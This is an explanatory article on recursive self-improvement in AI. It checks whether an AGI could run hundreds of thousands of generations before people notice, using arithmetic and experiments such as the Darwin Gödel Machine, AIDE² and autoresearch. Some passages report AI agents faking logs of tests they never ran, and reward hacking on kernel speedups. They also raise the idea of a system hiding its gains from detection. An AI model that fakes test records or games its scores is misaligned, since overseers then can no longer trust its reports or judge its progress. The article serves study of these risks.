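# How fast a self-improving AGI could iterate, and whether its growth would resemble accelerated evolution

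## The claim and what would have to be true

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI improves AI systems, including itself, and the improved system carries out the next round. The idea dates from the early decades of computing and was long a thought experiment. AI companies now use their models to write code and run experiments for their next models, so how fast the loop can run has become a practical question. Most of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do almost any intellectual work people do, including AI research.

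People often argue in public discussion that an AGI, being software, can copy itself and edit the copy. With enough computing power, it can make thousands of different edits at once and run each edited copy in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where a bad edit does no harm. It then keeps the copy that performs best and repeats the process with it. Because circuits are fast and can run continuously, the AGI could go through hundreds of thousands of generations before anyone noticed. A hundred thousand human generations, at 25 years each, span two and a half million years, which reaches back to roughly the beginnings of the genus *Homo*. On this view, an AGI that went through that much evolution in a week or a month would be as far beyond its makers as they are beyond their apelike ancestors.

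*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) comes nearest to this in print. It describes a hypothetical scenario in which AIs take over the development of new AIs. They copy their own code and change it as easily as any other program, at rates of up to "hundreds or thousands of times per hour". Several generations pass in minutes, and millions or billions in a human lifetime. Hendrycks writes that the number of generations matters for evolution, not absolute time. At a thousand modifications an hour, 100,000 of them take a little over four days; at a hundred an hour, they take about six weeks. The popular number therefore follows directly from Hendrycks's rates, but those rates are part of the scenario and aren't based on measurements.

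### Where the argument comes from

The claim goes back to a short passage by the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, traces Good's version back to 1959.

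Good's passage doesn't give the length of a design round or the number of rounds. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical treatment, points out that even the repetition of rounds is only implicit. When Good mentions a machine changing itself, he means hardware, and says it could improve itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". He also pictures people being present, and calls the machine the last invention they need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

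The comparison with evolution got its modern form from the science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) observed that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can run what-ifs in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run those simulations faster still. The event that sets off the runaway might surprise even the researchers involved, who thought they were "just tweaking some parameters". The claim about hundreds of thousands of generations fits awkwardly with this argument, in which humans outpace evolution because they can think a problem through without waiting for generations to pass.

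Sam Harris argued from raw speed in a 2016 talk recounted by the Future of Life Institute. He reasoned that electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no smarter than a team of researchers would do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. The multiplication is about right (a million weeks is a little over 19,000 years), but the speedup applies to AI research only if thinking is the slow part. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that experiments and training runs still take time, and describes a feedback loop that could unfold over months.

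Leopold Aschenbrenner's estimate, in the *Situational Awareness* chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, is also much more modest than the popular claim, though still bold. He imagines automated researchers equal to more than 100,000 times the research staff of a leading lab, and expects them to compress a decade of progress in algorithms into less than a year. He therefore expects a hundred-thousandfold increase in labour to speed up progress by a factor of ten or somewhat more, and he does not count generations.

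### What there is to change, and what one cycle is

A present-day AI system is built around a model, a neural network that is in effect one enormous formula. Its billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine what the model does. A training run sets the weights automatically. A program feeds the network examples, such as text with the next word hidden, measures how wrong each output is, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times, using thousands of chips for the largest models. The model runs inside a harness, ordinary program code that supplies its prompts (the standing instructions it works under), its memory, its tools and its procedure for searching among possible answers.

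Hendrycks describes an AI editing itself like any other computer program, which fits the harness well but the weights poorly. A program can overwrite a weight instantly, but the billions of weights aren't labelled by what they do, and the usual way to find better values is more training.

Whichever part the AI works on, each cycle has the same four steps: propose a change, build it, test it, then keep or discard it. Suppose an AI that writes software tends to lose track of early error messages. It proposes a new note-taking routine, writes the code, runs the altered copy in a sandbox on fifty programming tasks, and compares the score with the old one. If the score is higher, the next cycle starts from the altered copy. If the change is a new training method, the build step is a training run. Human researchers already work this way. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes AI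 research as painstaking labour, much of it spent adjusting settings, running thousands of tests and comparing what the models produce.

The cycle also has everything that natural selection requires. Biologists often cite the requirements in the form that Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave them; Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls it perhaps the most commonly cited summary. In plain terms:

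- **Variation:** individuals differ from one another.
- **Inheritance:** offspring resemble their parents in whatever affects survival and reproduction.
- **Selection:** some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others.

Lewontin stressed that these principles specify no mechanism, so anything with the three properties may evolve, whether a molecule or a whole population. In a self-editing AI, the proposed edits supply the variation, copying the current best version supplies the inheritance, and the test score is the basis for selection. Alan Turing drew nearly the same parallel in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), comparing the structure of a learning machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause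 of a weakness can probably think of a mutation that will help. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies the scheme to the whole industry. It describes families of models as replicating when companies deploy them, varying through training, and competing for computing power, capital and attention.

So it is fair to call the process evolution, but that shows very little about where it leads. Lewontin recounts test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which bare RNA molecules, given a copying enzyme and raw materials, doubled in number every minute, and mutants that copied faster in those conditions took over. At that pace, 100,000 doublings take about ten weeks, which is close to the schedule in the popular claim, but the selection was for RNA that copied well in a test tube.

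### Three things "generation" can mean

In biology, a generation is a complete new organism, which then has to survive. In AI, the claim is easy to meet if a generation means a candidate tried, hard if it means a change kept, and absurd if it means a whole new model trained.

If every candidate counts, reaching hundreds of thousands is not difficult. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematics problem in September 2026. If each of 10,000 sandboxes tested ten variants, one after another, the total would be 100,000. But candidates tested at the same time don't build on one another. If each round passes on one winner, ten rounds of 10,000 candidates produce only ten generations in the biological sense. The process has a width of 10,000, the number of candidates tried at the same time, and a depth of ten, the number of successive cycles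 that each build on the last.

Counting only the changes that are kept gives a number closer to the biologist's. An *effective generation* is a cycle whose change passes the test and becomes the basis for later cycles. These generations must happen in sequence, because the five-hundredth change has to work on top of the previous 499. Whether an AI could complete 100,000 of them unnoticed is a quantitative question. Even effective generations vary in size, since a reworded prompt and a new training method each count as one.

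The claim fails if each iteration has to be a new model. Ord says the loops that could feed self-improvement take very different amounts of time: seconds to redesign a harness, months to develop a better pretraining process (the long first stage of a training run), and decades to develop a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machinery. Producing 100,000 models would take more than 8,000 years at one a month, or 274 years at one a day.

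It is misleading to reach the large number by counting candidates and then describe each one as a new and better model. Hendrycks's comparison with human generations is open to the same objection, because a human generation is a whole new set of people, while a change that an AI can make a thousand times an hour is an edit.

### The arithmetic

Two more terms make it possible to check the claim. The *detection window* is the time between the start of a self-improvement process and the moment people notice it. The *acceptance rate* is the share of proposed changes that survive. For a loop that tries one change per cycle:

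sequential cycles = detection window ÷ cycle time

effective generations = sequential cycles × acceptance rate

Cycle time, which Ord calls generation time, is the wall-clock time one full cycle takes. The table shows how short it must be to reach the low end of "hundreds of thousands". The last column assumes, for illustration, that one change in ten survives.

| Detection window | Cycle time needed for 100,000 cycles | Cycle time needed for 100,000 effective generations, at one in ten |
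|---|---|---|
| One week | 6 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| One month (30 days) | 26 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| One year | 5.3 minutes | 32 seconds |

All four steps have to fit into the time shown. In the one-week case, the AI has six seconds to think of a change, write it, run the altered copy on enough tasks to learn something, and decide whether to keep it. For 300,000 cycles, each time shown must be divided by three. A loop with a one-hour cycle would complete 168 cycles in a week and 8,760 in a year. If one cycle in ten produces an effective generation, that is 876 effective generations a year.

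Testing many candidates per cycle in parallel sandboxes raises the share of cycles that turn up something worth keeping, but there can never be more effective generations than cycles. Abundant computing power can therefore relax the requirement from the last column towards the middle one, but can relax it further only by shortening the cycle.

Neither formula includes the gain per kept change, which can matter more than the number of changes. If gains compound, a hundred thousand kept changes of 0.001% each multiply performance by about 2.7, while the same number of 0.01% changes multiplies it by about 22,000. Real gains may shrink over time or fail to compound. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* recasts Good's argument as a question about the growth a system gets from reinvesting its intelligence in becoming more intelligent, and calls it an open problem. Vinge, who expected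 the runaway to happen, raised a similar worry when he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

The claim then depends on four quantities: cycle time, acceptance rate, gain per kept change and detection window. Making one more favourable tends to make another less so. A quick test shortens the cycle but makes it harder to distinguish a real improvement from a lucky score. Harness edits are the fastest changes to make, but Ord expects a loop limited to them to run out of improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same. Large gains reduce the number of generations needed, but they are also easier to detect, unless the system has become good enough to hide them.

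## What an AI can change about itself

A present-day system has at least four layers that an AI could work on. From shallowest to deepest, they are the harness around the model, the model's weights, the data and training code that produce the next model, and the chips that run all of it. The popular claim that an AI could edit "its own code" treats these layers as one. Edits to deeper layers can change more, but are harder to test. Most of the detailed evidence on repeated self-editing comes from edits to the harness.

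### Prompts and harness code

Editing the harness means changing text files. An agent (a model whose harness lets it act on its own, such as by running programs) might reword its standing instructions, give itself a tool that opens part of a long file instead of all of it, or add a step in which it drafts three answers and picks one. It can read the old version, see what each part is for, and restore it if the new one fails. Some agents edit their harness in the middle of a job. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while fixing a software problem.

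Edits of this kind change how well a system uses the model it has, such as how much of its budget it wastes, what it keeps in memory, and whether it catches its own mistakes. They don't add to the model's knowledge or improve its reasoning. The experiments below show that this still leaves a lot of room for improvement, but the system needs some way to decide which edits to keep.

### From proof to testing

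The strictest rule for keeping an edit is to require proof that it is beneficial. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after finding such a proof.

The machine starts with one part that deals with the outside world by any ordinary method and another that searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, whatever is known about the environment, and the machine's own initial code. A utility function defines success, typically as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its lifetime. The searcher generates possible rewrites of the code along with attempted proofs, and stops when it has proved that running a particular rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then runs that rewrite, which may replace any of the code, including the proof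 searcher.

If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later, so the value of waiting already includes that chance. A proof that switching now beats waiting therefore also shows that no better rewrite is worth waiting for. Schmidhuber concludes that every self-change is globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function, so the machine can't make a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

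Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove, so Schmidhuber notes that the machine has to ignore some rewrites that would help. It also has to ignore rewrites that it can't prove useful with its limited time and memory.

For present-day AI, the problem starts before the search for a proof, because nobody has the axioms needed to prove that a change would help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a new tool for running tests. The tool should help, but one that suits a particular setup may confuse the agent in another, and the effect depends on how the model was trained. A proof would need axioms that imply how billions of weights will respond to the tool on software the agent has never seen, and greater skill at proving theorems wouldn't supply them.

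Zhang and colleagues drop the proof and instead test the altered agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. They compare this to biological evolution, where nothing verifies a mutation in advance. Testing makes the idea workable but removes Schmidhuber's guarantee. A score is evidence only about tasks like those in the benchmark, and a search that follows scores can get stuck on a version that no single edit improves.

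### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues' system starts from one simple coding agent. The agent has a frozen model, whose weights don't change, and two tools, one that runs commands and one that views files or overwrites them whole. Each iteration produces a new agent, and the system archives every agent that still works, including mediocre ones.

To begin an iteration, the program draws a parent from the archive at random, with the odds tilted by this weight:

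weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working children)

An agent's score is the fraction of benchmark tasks it solved, and its working children are the offspring that can still edit code. Its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the agents' weights. A new agent has a weight of 0.5 if it solves 50% of the tasks and about 0.05 if it solves 20%. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight also drops to 0.05. The formula therefore favours high-scoring agents with few working children, though even a weak agent keeps some chance of selection.

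In the next step, the self-edit, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, phrased as a request to a software engineer. The parent then carries out the request on its own code to produce a child.

The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from public Python software projects. To save money, the system tests each child in stages. The child first tries ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more. If it then scores above 40% and ranks in the archive's top two, it gets another 140. Any child that runs and can edit code joins the archive, even if it did worse than its parent.

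After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Only 51.3% of the agents generated in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. That run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues describe the fees for model use as significant.

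The agent discovered changes of the kind a competent engineer might try. It learned to view files by line and replace single passages, to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose among them, and to take its earlier attempts into account. It performed about as well as the best open-source agent whose score the SWE-bench team had reproduced, but still worse than the best commercial agents.

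How much of the gain was recursive? Zhang and colleagues ran versions of the system with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the original agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose from 20% to 39%. Nineteen of the thirty points gained therefore needed no recursion, and letting improved agents do the editing added the other eleven. The archive mattered about as much. Two of the winning agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents but led to better agents. A system that always built on the current best agent would have discarded both.

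Some of the gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used during the search, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on Polyglot showed smaller gains with other models. It raised the score from 32.0% to 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 35.6% to 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues count these differences as evidence of general improvement, but they seem too small to support that conclusion well.

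The models were frozen, and the agents could not change the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. They could still tamper with their scores, however. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which built the system with a university laboratory, mentions agents that faked logs of tests they had never run.

Later systems changed these fixed rules or opened them to editing. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges a potential parent by the success of its whole clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* calls this measure clade-level metaproductivity. An agent with a modest score of its own can still be a good parent if its descendants do well. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that hyperagents can edit the procedure that produces the edits, and that they show gains across several domains. A hyperagent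 that keeps proposing useless changes could in principle rewrite how it generates them. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could influence that process only by becoming better programmers.

### AIDE²: a research agent that rewrites research agents

Skill at fixing software is a rather indirect measure of skill at improving AI. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at the company Weco AI tried to measure skill at improving AI more directly in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). Their system, AIDE², consists of two nested loops.

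In the inner loop, a research agent receives a working program and a number to improve, such as the accuracy of a trained model. It proposes a new version, runs it, checks the score and tries again until it has spent a fixed sum of money. It then submits one solution of its choice, which the system scores on data the agent never saw. The agent's grade is the average of its results over many tasks, which involve training models, devising algorithms for contest-style puzzles, or improving harnesses.

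The outer loop improves the inner agent's code. A second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the best one so far. The system grades the rewrite by running the whole inner loop, and keeps it only if the grade goes up. Since every version gets the same budget, a higher grade has to come from better use of the money.

Throughout, the outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7 and all the inner agents used Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model. Neither model's weights changed.

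The main run lasted eight days without human intervention. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system kept seven (about 7%), at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two other complete runs kept two and four rewrites. In the terms of the popular claim, the main run produced seven effective generations in eight days.

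The system selected the agents for their high grades, so the grades alone can't show that the agents became better researchers. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested them on four benchmarks that weren't used in the selection.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | After step 47 | After step 85 | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: programming-contest puzzles (contest rating) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
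| MLE-Bench: data-science competitions (percentile, 0 to 1) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench: machine-learning research code (improvement) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2: weather forecasting (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The improved agents beat the starting one in every test. Against the human-built agent, they won clearly on the contest puzzles and narrowly on the competitions, and tied on research code, where the difference is well within the margin of error. The weather result is the most striking because nothing in the selection tasks resembled it. It comes from a single task with three runs per agent, but both improved agents reached nearly the same result every time, while the other two varied widely.

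The seven rewrites changed how the agent chose what to work on and what it put in its prompts. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and included the full history of earlier attempts in most of its prompts. The final agent alternates among five strategies, including "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", and gives more turns to the more successful ones. Every five steps, it takes the best solution so far and develops it under a different strategy. It also replaces the growing history with a short summary. By the end of a run, this made the prompts 7 to 50 times smaller, depending on the benchmark. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget can buy more attempts.

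In one rewrite, the agent added a small patch to stop one task's scoring program from crashing on every test case when a single one failed. Other additions were useless. For example, a rule meant to avoid choosing solutions that had scored well by luck never changed the choice. Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which parts of the final agent drive its performance and which are leftovers.

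In the rejected rewrites, the outer agent tried many standard ideas from the literature on search, such as separate populations that exchange members, tournaments with a model as judge, and majority votes. Most of the examples listed lowered the grade. Several fell short by only 0.004 to 0.007, which is less than the grade varies from run to run, so the system may have discarded some good changes.

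Srikanth and colleagues also looked at reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. They asked the agents to speed up kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics chip. An agent saw only how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then used the kernel in the training of a real model, and counted a hack if it crashed there or kept less than half of its apparent speedup. The hacking rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% after step 47 and 32% after step 85, although the grade had never measured hacking. The rate for the human-built agent was 39%. The final agent adds a reminder to every request for code, saying that private data will decide the score. This probably contributed to the drop, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

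A better harness can improve results more than a model upgrade on one kind of work and barely improve them on another. Srikanth and colleagues tested the first and last agents with stronger models and a larger budget. On the contest puzzles, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the final harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the starting one. Part of that gain came from fixing a defect. In this comparison, 48 of the starting agent's runs ended early because its prompts grew longer than the model could read. On the data-science competitions, the new harness made no measurable difference to Fable 5's performance.

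### The ignition test

Throughout the eight-day run, the outer agent making the improvements was always Weco's human-built one, never one of the improved agents. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. Good had something stronger in mind, in which the better machine designs the next one. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey mainly about robots, distinguishes recursion from a fixed procedure that keeps producing better versions of a system. For the process to be recursive, the part that makes the revisions has to get better at making them, and then use that gain to improve itself again.

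Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately, in what they call the ignition test. They put the agent from step 47 in the outer loop, where it had to improve a copy of itself. In the other arm, the human-built agent had the same job with the same starting point. Each arm had three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 with the self-improved agent in the outer loop and 0.782 with the human-built one. Runs with the self-improved agent came close to their final level after about 20 steps, and the others after about 40, which might mean that the self-improved agent makes improvements faster. Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because each arm had only three runs and the runs differed widely, and they say a decisive test would be prohibitively expensive.

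Even so, an agent produced by a few days of automated search was about as good at making improvements as one that took people two years to build. But the popular claim depends on each generation being better at producing the next, and this test showed no clear sign of that. The Darwin Gödel Machine offers more support, because its score was eleven points lower when the original agent made every edit.

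### Why weights are harder to edit than code

None of these experiments changed the model, which holds most of the system's knowledge and skill. An AI clever enough to rewrite its harness might also be able to improve its weights by editing the file that stores them.

A model can't see its weights while it works. It takes in and produces text in units called tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The weights process the text but aren't part of it. Pasting them in would be impractical, because a small model has about seven billion weights, and even at one token per weight they would fill seven thousand inputs of a million tokens each. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known attempt at self-editing below the harness, and notes that putting the weights into the model's input is infeasible.

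An agent with the right permissions could still overwrite the weights in the file, but it wouldn't know what to write. People wrote the harness to be readable, with named parts, so a programmer can usually trace a fault to one part and change it while leaving the rest intact. But a single weight can affect the outputs for a vast range of inputs, and a skill such as finding errors in a proof depends on a great many weights together, so there is no single line to correct.

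Researchers edit weights directly in narrow cases. Zweiger and colleagues mention methods that try to locate the particular weights behind a single fact, which could be used to update the name of a country's president, for example. But nobody knows which weights to alter, and by how much, to make a model a better scientist. Training avoids this problem because it adjusts each weight without anyone needing to understand what the weight does. So in practice, an AI has to change its weights by choosing what to train on.

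An AI can change itself without retraining its whole network. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of a model that researchers have updated after its release. These range from the layers that rescale signals inside the network, through small add-on sets of weights called adapters, to the whole network.

Zweiger and colleagues used adapters in SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own study notes. The model reads a passage and produces a "self-edit", in this case a list of statements that follow from the passage. The system fine-tunes the model on the notes (a short extra round of training), then asks it questions about the passage without showing it again. The score measures how good the notes were, and an outer loop trains the model to write more notes like those that scored best.

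With no training on the passages, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly, and training on the passages alone barely helped (33.5%). Training on notes it wrote before any practice raised the figure to 39.7%. After two rounds of learning to write notes, it reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it scored after training on notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Further rounds added little.

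In a second experiment, on visual puzzles, a smaller model chose its own training settings and ways of varying the examples, such as rotating or flipping them. Practice at making these choices raised its success rate from 20% to 72.5%. Zweiger and colleagues tested it on only eight puzzles, which they had picked because a good configuration was known to solve them.

SEAL also had a problem that harness edits largely avoid, called catastrophic forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model's weights after each passage in a series, its performance on earlier passages gradually declined. A loop that edits weights thousands of times in sequence would have to solve this problem, or keep retraining on old material, to preserve its earlier edits.

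The model's freedom was also limited. In both SEAL and a follow-up study, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), the model supplied only training data and settings, and a fixed procedure updated it. The follow-up notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects new data or rewrites the harness.

### Training the next model

An AI can also train another model instead of changing its own weights. It can write or select the data, change the training program, adjust the settings and launch the run. This can change much more than notes on a passage can, because a full training run determines nearly everything a model can do, and the AI can also change the network's design. Any improvement is in the new model, not the AI that trained it, so the new model has to take over the work for the loop to continue.

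The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite the scripts that train their models. Zhang and colleagues considered this but left it out because of the computing power it would take. Srikanth and colleagues cite other systems that handle separate parts of training, such as generating training data, selecting data for the first stage of training, or improving the procedure for that stage.

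The most publicised case came in July 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, with Sol as the largest and Luna as the cheapest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a short, rather vague prompt to find the right training configuration, pick suitable chips, start the training script and check that everything was running properly. The job was Luna's post-training, the stage that shapes a model's skills and behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text.

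Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, corrected this account, describing something more modest than one AI creating another. Most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, and Sol's task was to adapt it to a smaller model and run it. Liu still thought this was "a huge deal", since the work might otherwise have taken two researchers an extra two weeks.

Sol's work on the training layer saved skilled labour, but it didn't produce a model better than Sol at improving AI. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the launch announcement, includes a combined score for tasks that bear on recursive self-improvement, such as debugging research systems, writing kernels and improving another model. Sol scored 57.9%, up from 41.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Luna, which Sol had helped to train, scored 41.9%. A considerably lower score was to be expected, since OpenAI wanted Luna to be cheap. OpenAI's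 *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the accompanying safety report, states that none of the three models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

### Chips

Hardware is the bottom layer. An AI edits it by changing the description of a circuit, which specifies the components, how they connect and where they sit. A better chip makes every computation faster or cheaper, including the training runs and tests that all the other layers depend on. It doesn't add to the knowledge stored in a given model. The same weights on a chip twice as fast produce essentially the same answers in half the time.

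Some of that benefit is available without new hardware, because kernels determine how efficiently a program uses existing chips. Sol scored 61.1% on OpenAI's kernel-writing test, compared with 29.3% for GPT-5.5. Because a kernel is code, an agent can test a new one in a sandbox and discard it if it fails.

An AI can also design and simulate a new chip in software, but someone then has to manufacture it. Luo and colleagues describe a similar boundary in robotics. A digital candidate takes computing time, and the old version is usually easy to restore, while a physical candidate also takes machine time and human attention and causes wear. Manufacturing chips requires a factory, and Ord estimates that the next generation of the most advanced chip-making machinery would take decades, far longer than an edit in a sandbox.

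## How long one cycle takes

The length of a cycle is the time it takes to think of a change and write it, build the altered system, test it, and read the result. Faster circuits directly shorten the thinking, but in the experiments published so far, building and testing usually took much longer than the thinking.

### Where the time goes

A language model writes its reasoning and code one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. More chips let a company run more copies of the model, but they do much less to speed up a single copy. Er (2026) reports in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, a post for the chipmaker Cerebras, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran at up to 750 tokens per second in August 2026. Er puts this at 11 times the speed of Claude Fable 5, which implies about 68 tokens per second for Fable 5.

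Some less capable models run faster. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model nearly 7 times faster than GPU clouds* (2026) reports 981 tokens per second for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. Willison (2026) noted higher speeds in February, with more than 1,200 tokens per second for OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark and 17,000 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that the start-up Taalas built into a custom chip.

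If a proposal takes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and code, Fable 5 would need 73 seconds to write it, Sol at its fastest just under seven, and the Taalas chip about 0.3. The one-week version of the popular claim allows six seconds for the entire cycle, so Sol would exceed the limit just by writing the proposal. The Taalas chip would leave more than five seconds for the rest of the cycle, but its model is far too weak to do AI research.

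Building a change to the harness takes seconds or perhaps a few minutes, because a program only has to save the new files and start a sandbox. A change to the training method needs a training run, whose length depends mostly on the size of the model. Karpathy (2025) reports times for *nanochat*, a small open-source program that trains language models. On eight high-end chips, it trains a 12-layer model in about five minutes and one about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, in roughly two hours. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimated that a frontier training run took about three months as of March 2025, with one to two years between frontier models.

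Testing can take hours even when building takes seconds. AIDE² averaged 1.9 hours per proposal because it had to run each altered agent on a set of research tasks. Srikanth and colleagues say that evaluating a candidate cost much more than proposing it, so they could use a stronger model for the proposals. The Darwin Gödel Machine averaged 4.2 hours per iteration.

Some delays are outside the AI's control. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a project on computer models of cells in which an official grader accepted two submissions a day. The team's own scoring program checked every candidate, so the search could continue between official scores. But an AI that thought a thousand times faster would still have received only two official scores a day.

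Training is slightly random, so it may take several runs to get a reliable score. For the record that Karpathy set on March 3, 2026, nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists the results of seven identical training runs. Four beat the GPT-2 target and three missed it, so a single run could have been misleading. Each run took about two hours, so all seven would have taken about 14 hours one after another.

### Autoresearch

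The best-known fast loop comes from Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees. In *autoresearch* (2026), he describes giving an AI agent "a small but real LLM training setup" and leaving it to experiment overnight. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of model behind chatbots.

The agent can edit one file, which contains the network's design, the training procedure and the settings. It may not edit a second file, which prepares the data and scores the model. A person writes the agent's instructions in a third. The agent makes a change and trains the model on a single chip for exactly five minutes, not counting start-up and compilation (translating code into a form the chip can run). It then checks how well the model predicts unseen text. The score is in bits per byte, roughly the amount of information the model still lacks about each character, so lower is better. If the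 score improves, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old file and tries something else.

Karpathy chose a fixed time limit so that the agent could compare large and small networks fairly. He expected about 12 experiments an hour and 100 in a night. VentureBeat's *Andrej Karpathy's new open source autoresearch* reports 126 in one overnight run, and adlrocha's blog post *Auto-research* gives 10.5 hours for what appears to be the same run. That is one experiment every five minutes, which is the time limit itself and leaves no time for thinking or start-up. Runs that crashed early probably freed some time, but the agent can't have spent long thinking.

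The result that drew the most attention came from a two-day run in March 2026. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, or about one in every 35 experiments. Karpathy writes in his notes on the nanochat leaderboard that he used a private version of autoresearch on a 12-layer model, then moved the changes to a 24-layer one. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Running 700 experiments in two days means one every 4.1 minutes, slightly faster than consecutive five-minute runs would allow, so the private version can't have worked in quite the same way as the public one.

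If the 20 improvements contributed equally, each made training about 0.6% faster. An earlier entry on the same leaderboard cut training time by 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, mostly by switching to a different collection of training text that a user named ddudek had found. Karpathy had tried several other collections without success. This one change of data therefore sped up training more than the agent's 20 changes combined. The agent's gains were also less reliable than the total suggests. According to adlrocha, some gains from one session failed to reappear in the next, and Karpathy called them "fragile".

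Autoresearch isn't recursive self-improvement, because the agent tuned a different and much weaker model. As *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* points out, the agent itself was unchanged at the end of the run. Karpathy joked about where it might lead in his introduction, a mock history from the future in which swarms of agents claim to have reached "the 10,205th generation of the code base" and nobody can check. An agent running 12 experiments an hour would make that many attempts in five weeks, but at 20 kept changes every two days, it would take nearly three years to accumulate that many improvements.

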